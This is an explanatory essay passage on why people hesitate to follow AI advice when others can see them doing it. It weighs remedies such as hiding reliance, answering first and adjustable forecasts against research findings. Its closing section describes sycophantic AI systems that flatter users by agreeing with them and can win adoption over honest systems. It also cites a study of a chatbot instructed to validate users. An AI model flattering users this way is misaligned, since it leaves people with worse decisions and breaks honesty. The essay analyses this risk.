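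In November 2026, AI companies disagreed over whether people should hand decision-making power to AI. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think people will hand this power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases they should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured giving up human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries out a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

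Most of this dispute is about power, not status. A government can refuse to give an AI system any authority and still read its forecasts. Hanson's proposal for "futarchy" similarly separates setting goals from forecasting: elected representatives would define national welfare, and prediction markets would estimate which policies would increase it. This goes further than advice, because the government would have to adopt whichever policy the markets favoured. Hanson wants small trials first.

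The line is harder to keep in practice, because whoever chooses the questions and the measure of success also shapes the answer. People also easily overlook it in a public argument. A minister who has promised to keep humans in control may find it awkward to admit that a chatbot changed a budget forecast, even though the minister still decided what to spend.

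## Ways to lower the status cost, and their risks

A minister who finds it awkward to admit changing a budget forecast on a chatbot's advice could keep quiet about it. An organisation can give all its staff the same protection by hiding who followed AI advice and judging people only on their results. Other remedies leave reliance visible but try to make it less embarrassing. Most of them would make it easier to follow bad advice as well as good.

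### Judging people only on results

Hiding reliance on AI from the evaluator has the most direct evidence. The freelancers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* followed the AI's advice more often and were more accurate when the evaluator saw only their final accuracy.

To lower the status cost, an employer would have to keep data on reliance away from anyone who decides on pay, promotion or further work. Removing people's names is not enough, because the evaluator in that experiment saw only anonymous profiles, but the scores still helped decide who got a second job.

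Many workplaces already come close to this. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how workers use generative AI, describes offices where a sent email or a closed ticket counts as proof that someone did the work. Workers could regard AI help as efficiency rather than concealment because the output looked the same. They held back from using AI mainly when it mattered that the words were their own. The study recommends that employers define which parts of a job need a human and worry less about policing AI use. For example, a hospital could require a doctor to examine every patient without scoring doctors on how often they agree with the software.

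Results are a poor guide when there are few of them. If someone is right 80 percent of the time, their measured accuracy over 50 decisions will typically be off by about 6 percentage points through luck. The freelancers lost half that much accuracy when their reliance was visible, so a manager could not tell from one person's results whether they were using AI well. A board that makes five large decisions a year has even fewer results to judge by.

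Keeping people's use of AI advice secret also makes it harder to audit. Researchers needed the court's record of each judge's overrides to identify the 10 percent of bail judges who outperformed the algorithm. One compromise is to replace the names in such records with code names and let an auditor who has no influence over careers study them. But people may still worry about being judged. In Almog's experiment on Prolific, participants used the AI less when they expected a review by a caller who knew them only by number and could not affect their pay.

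Clients and colleagues may also have a right to know about AI use. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance work, 25.9 percent of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6 percent of freelancers said they would. The most common policy, at 39 percent, was to disclose AI use only if the client asked.

AI-assisted work can also burden the people who receive it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a survey in which 38 percent of US desk workers had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that someone else has to sort out. These workers estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. An employer can require labels on AI-assisted documents so that recipients know to check them, and still keep how often each author defers to AI private from managers.

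### Answering first

Someone who records an answer before seeing the AI's has shown that they can produce one. This may be why clinicians thought more highly of a physician who used AI only as a check. But if colleagues can see the first answer, they can also see every change of mind, and the evaluators on Upwork penalised such changes. The safest arrangement may be to tell everyone that staff answer first but show them only the final answers.

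Answering before seeing the AI's advice also affects accuracy. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants from witness testimony with help from a supposed AI system. In the first, 150 participants judged three cases, and the system contradicted the testimony in the last one. Across both experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment.

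This independence lowers accuracy when the AI is right, because people tend to defend the answer they have already given. Suppose that answering first lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by 30 points when the AI is wrong. The two effects cancel out if the AI is right 75 percent of the time. If it is right 95 percent of the time, answering first lowers overall accuracy by 8 points. Answering first therefore makes most sense when the system is weak or when a rare mistake would do serious harm.

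### Letting people adjust the output

People may also find it easier to accept an AI's answer if they can change it a little, because the final answer is then partly their own. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to forecast how well high school students had done on a maths test. Participants knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose to use it, compared with 76 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

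A second study, with 816 people, varied how far they could move the forecasts:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

In both studies, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors on average, because more of them used the model. Limiting adjustments to 2 percentiles also keeps any loss of accuracy small, since an adjustment can add at most 2 percentiles to a forecast's error.

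These results don't show that adjustment saves face, because nobody was watching the participants. The preference for adjustable forecasts may also not be specific to algorithms. In a supplementary study, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, which suggests a general wish for some control over an imperfect source.

Later tests partly support the finding. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) confirmed some of it but reported problems reproducing it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 percent of those who could not change them. The group that could adjust the predictions also had a lower average error, 110 bicycles compared with 128.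 A third group, which saw every prediction and could change it freely, had an average error of 100. The model's own average error was about 80, so people who edited its predictions tended to make them worse.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested transparency by showing about half of the participants charts of how the model used the weather, the time and the type of day. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 percent chose it after seeing the charts and 60.2 percent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average error was slightly lower with the charts, but that could also be due to chance. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy. The experiment suggests that static charts do little to persuade people to use the model, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

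*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports a more worrying result. In the study, 292 people chose between forecasts from an algorithm and forecasts from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they had to accept the forecasts as they were, and the option to adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points. But the adjustments made the forecasts less accurate on average, and people were less likely to adjust the forecasts with the largest errors.

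### Correcting false beliefs about other people

People sometimes fear disapproval that hardly exists. This can happen through pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. If that is the problem, telling people what most others think should help.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this in Saudi Arabia, where few wives worked outside the home. They gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, grouped by neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

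Half of the men then learned the true figure. All of them chose between a gift card and signing their wife up for a job-matching service. Without the correction, 23 percent chose the service, and with it the share was 9 percentage points higher. The correction had no effect on men who had not underestimated the support.

Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives of men who had learned the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. The study was too small to show whether more of them were working. In a separate experiment, a survey company told some women looking for work about the level of support among men nationally. This raised the share who chose a better-paid job outside the home over the same job done from home, from 18 to 33 percent.

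*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the finding of underestimated support among Saudi students, but found different patterns when questions concerned effects on the family. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, found that Americans also vastly underestimate how many others behave in climate-friendly ways, and that correcting this belief makes them more willing to act.

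People seem to make a similar mistake about AI. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey and three laboratory experiments in which people consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less willing to adopt it. But part of the effect arose because they also expected AI to be less useful and riskier, which is doubt about the technology rather than fear of losing respect. The research measured intentions, which people often don't act on.

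A more serious problem is that people can like AI and still think less of someone who relies on it. The Saudi correction worked because the men had overestimated the disapproval, but the penalty on Upwork and in Atlassian's experiment was real.

Under the threshold rule from the Upwork experiment, telling workers the true penalty helps only those who had overestimated it. Suppose an AI is right 85 percent of the time and the true penalty is 0.36. A worker who believes the penalty is 0.60 follows the AI only when less than 25 percent sure of their own answer, and learning the truth raises that cutoff to 49 percent. For a worker who believes the penalty is 0.20, learning the truth lowers the cutoff from 65 percent to 49 percent.

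Some groups are probably too optimistic about how others see AI. *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong* (Lovich, Meier and Taylor, 2025) reports that 76 percent of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, while only 31 percent of non-managers agreed. The Chicago students in The Hechinger Report's article may also have overestimated how many of their peers used AI. If they did, publishing the real figure would make AI use look less normal.

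An organisation should first ask its staff how they would judge a colleague who relied on AI, and how they think others would. If the answers differ, it should correct what staff believe about each other's views. If both answers are harsh, it has to change how staff judge the use of AI or hide that use from them.

### Making AI use ordinary

If an AI system assesses every case automatically, nobody has to ask for its help, so colleagues can't infer from its use who needed it. This removes the status cost of asking for advice but not of following it, because colleagues may still see who gave up their own answer for the system's.

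Respected people could reduce the status cost by saying openly when an AI system changed their minds. Observers would have less reason to link reliance on AI with a lack of skill, and people with a strong reputation can best withstand the risk. No experiment seems to have tested whether this works. In the study by Kornowicz et al., a norm set by a manager had no clearly different effect from one set by coworkers.

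A norm in favour of AI can also keep people from reporting its failures. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) found that people's willingness to disclose AI use depended on the audience. Some would tell colleagues but not clients. One lecturer would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because those colleagues were "in love with AI". They would then keep using AI for a task it had already failed at.

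Compulsory use carries a similar risk, because staff may stop disagreeing. Prison officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. The program shows its rating first, and the official confirms or changes it. According to research that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may not be careless, since an 18 percent risk could be well above average. But they do not see that figure when they use the program, so they have little basis for deciding when to overrule it. If managers also rewarded agreement, decisions would get worse, as they do in Almog's model when the penalty for reliance becomes a reward.

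### Having a trusted person present the advice

A board could ask its secretary or an outside statistician to present an AI forecast at every meeting. No director would then have to be the first to raise it, and directors who followed the forecast would be deferring to an established procedure rather than to a chatbot a colleague had consulted.

The evidence that having a respected person present a program's advice lowers the status cost is indirect. The clinic's endorsement reassured doctors in Singapore that their X-ray program was accurate, but in experiments by Arkes and colleagues, a prestigious medical centre's name did not protect doctors' standing. A respected presenter might protect it better, because only the presenter would have to consult the program.

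The presenter also gains power by choosing the question, the model and which results to show. The board can limit this by agreeing on the questions in advance and asking to see the full output. Presenters may be tempted to omit that the advice came from AI to make it more acceptable. This would mislead any director who had already consulted the same model, because one opinion would look like two. It could also backfire, as *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people who compared the two directly viewed open AI use more favourably than secret use.

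### What researchers have tested

Most tests of ways to increase the use of algorithms concern distrust. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was a small 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use an algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest further testing the effect of telling people how many others found an algorithm useful. That information could reduce fear of disapproval, but it is also evidence that the algorithm works, so an increase in use would not show whether people feared disapproval less or trusted the algorithm more.

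Some remedies address doubts about accuracy. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who used an algorithm more when it was labeled as "learning". The label counters the belief that people improve with practice and algorithms do not. It would do little for a manager who already thinks the algorithm is right but does not want to be seen following it.

| Remedy | Tests on status costs | Tests on distrust or accuracy |
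|---|---|---|
| Hide individual reliance | Raised reliance and accuracy | None needed, as the AI stayed the same |
| Reassure the evaluator about workers' quality | No benefit | None |
| Use AI as a check | Improved observers' ratings; effect on users unknown | Reduced the harm from wrong advice |
| Allow adjustments | None | Raised use; mixed effects on accuracy |
| Correct beliefs about others | Worked for women's employment in Saudi Arabia; untested for AI reliance | Underestimating others' support lowered intentions to adopt AI |
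| Make AI use the norm | Slightly reduced imagined regret, perhaps for other reasons | Hard to separate from evidence that the AI works |
| Use a trusted presenter | None | Indirect evidence from endorsements |
| Explain the model or label it as learning | None | No clear effect for charts; more use with the label |

An organisation can test whether status concerns stop staff from following AI advice by giving them the same advice in private for a few weeks. If they follow it much more often than they did in public, hiding their reliance on AI should help more than showing them again that the advice is accurate. If nothing changes, the cause is more likely to be distrust, overconfidence or self-image.

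### The case for keeping some embarrassment

Embarrassment at copying a machine can stop people from deferring to it carelessly. Suppose someone believes an AI is right 90 percent of the time when it is actually right 70 percent of the time. Without a status cost, they would follow it whenever they were less than 90 percent sure of their own answer. A status cost equivalent to 20 percentage points of accuracy would lower that cutoff to 70 percent, the correct level. But it would also lower the cutoff of someone who already knew the AI's true accuracy, from 70 to 50 percent.

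Over-reliance on AI is a problem. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that they would use AI on 33 percent of tasks but used it on 47 percent. For the easy versions of the tasks, they predicted 20 percent but used it on 38 percent, and there was no evidence that this saved time or effort. A little embarrassment about asking AI to do something easy might do these people no harm. Over-reliance can do more damage when the advice is wrong. Agudo and colleagues describe a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9 percent when a support system wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable.

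The Upwork experiment is evidence against depending on embarrassment, though. Workers whose reliance on AI was visible deferred to it less, but they were no more careful about when to defer. When they kept their own answers, they were if anything less accurate than workers whose reliance was private.

A group could lower the status cost of following AI advice by making it embarrassing only for people who haven't checked the advice. For example, a committee could ask any member who proposes following or ignoring an AI forecast to explain what would make the forecast wrong. Members who had thought about it could then follow the AI without looking careless. However, fluent speakers can still defend a bad decision, and the explanations take time, so this suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones.

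### Advice that flatters

An AI system can spare users the status cost of changing their minds by agreeing with them, because someone who is told they were right all along does not have to back down in front of anyone.

Choosing an AI by how readily staff accept its advice can favor a flattering system over a more useful one. Suppose a manager first estimates a cost at 100 when the true figure is 160. An honest system estimates 160, and the manager moves 30 percent of the way, to 118, which is 42 too low. A flattering system estimates 105, and the manager accepts that in full, which is 55 too low. The flattering system leaves the manager with the larger error, but its weight of advice is 1, compared with 0.3 for the honest system.

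People can apparently recognise a chatbot's flattery and still be swayed by it, so warning them may not be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people talked about a personal problem with a chatbot that was instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Labels warning them about this changed how they saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence.

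The other ways of making advice easier to accept can also be misused. Letting people adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles might well lead them to accept a poor model, or one that a supplier designed to favour its own products. To guard against this, an organisation can record what people would have decided without the AI, then compare both that decision and the final one with what later happened. These records would reveal how much each person relied on the AI, so the organisation would again have to keep them from anyone who decides pay or promotion.
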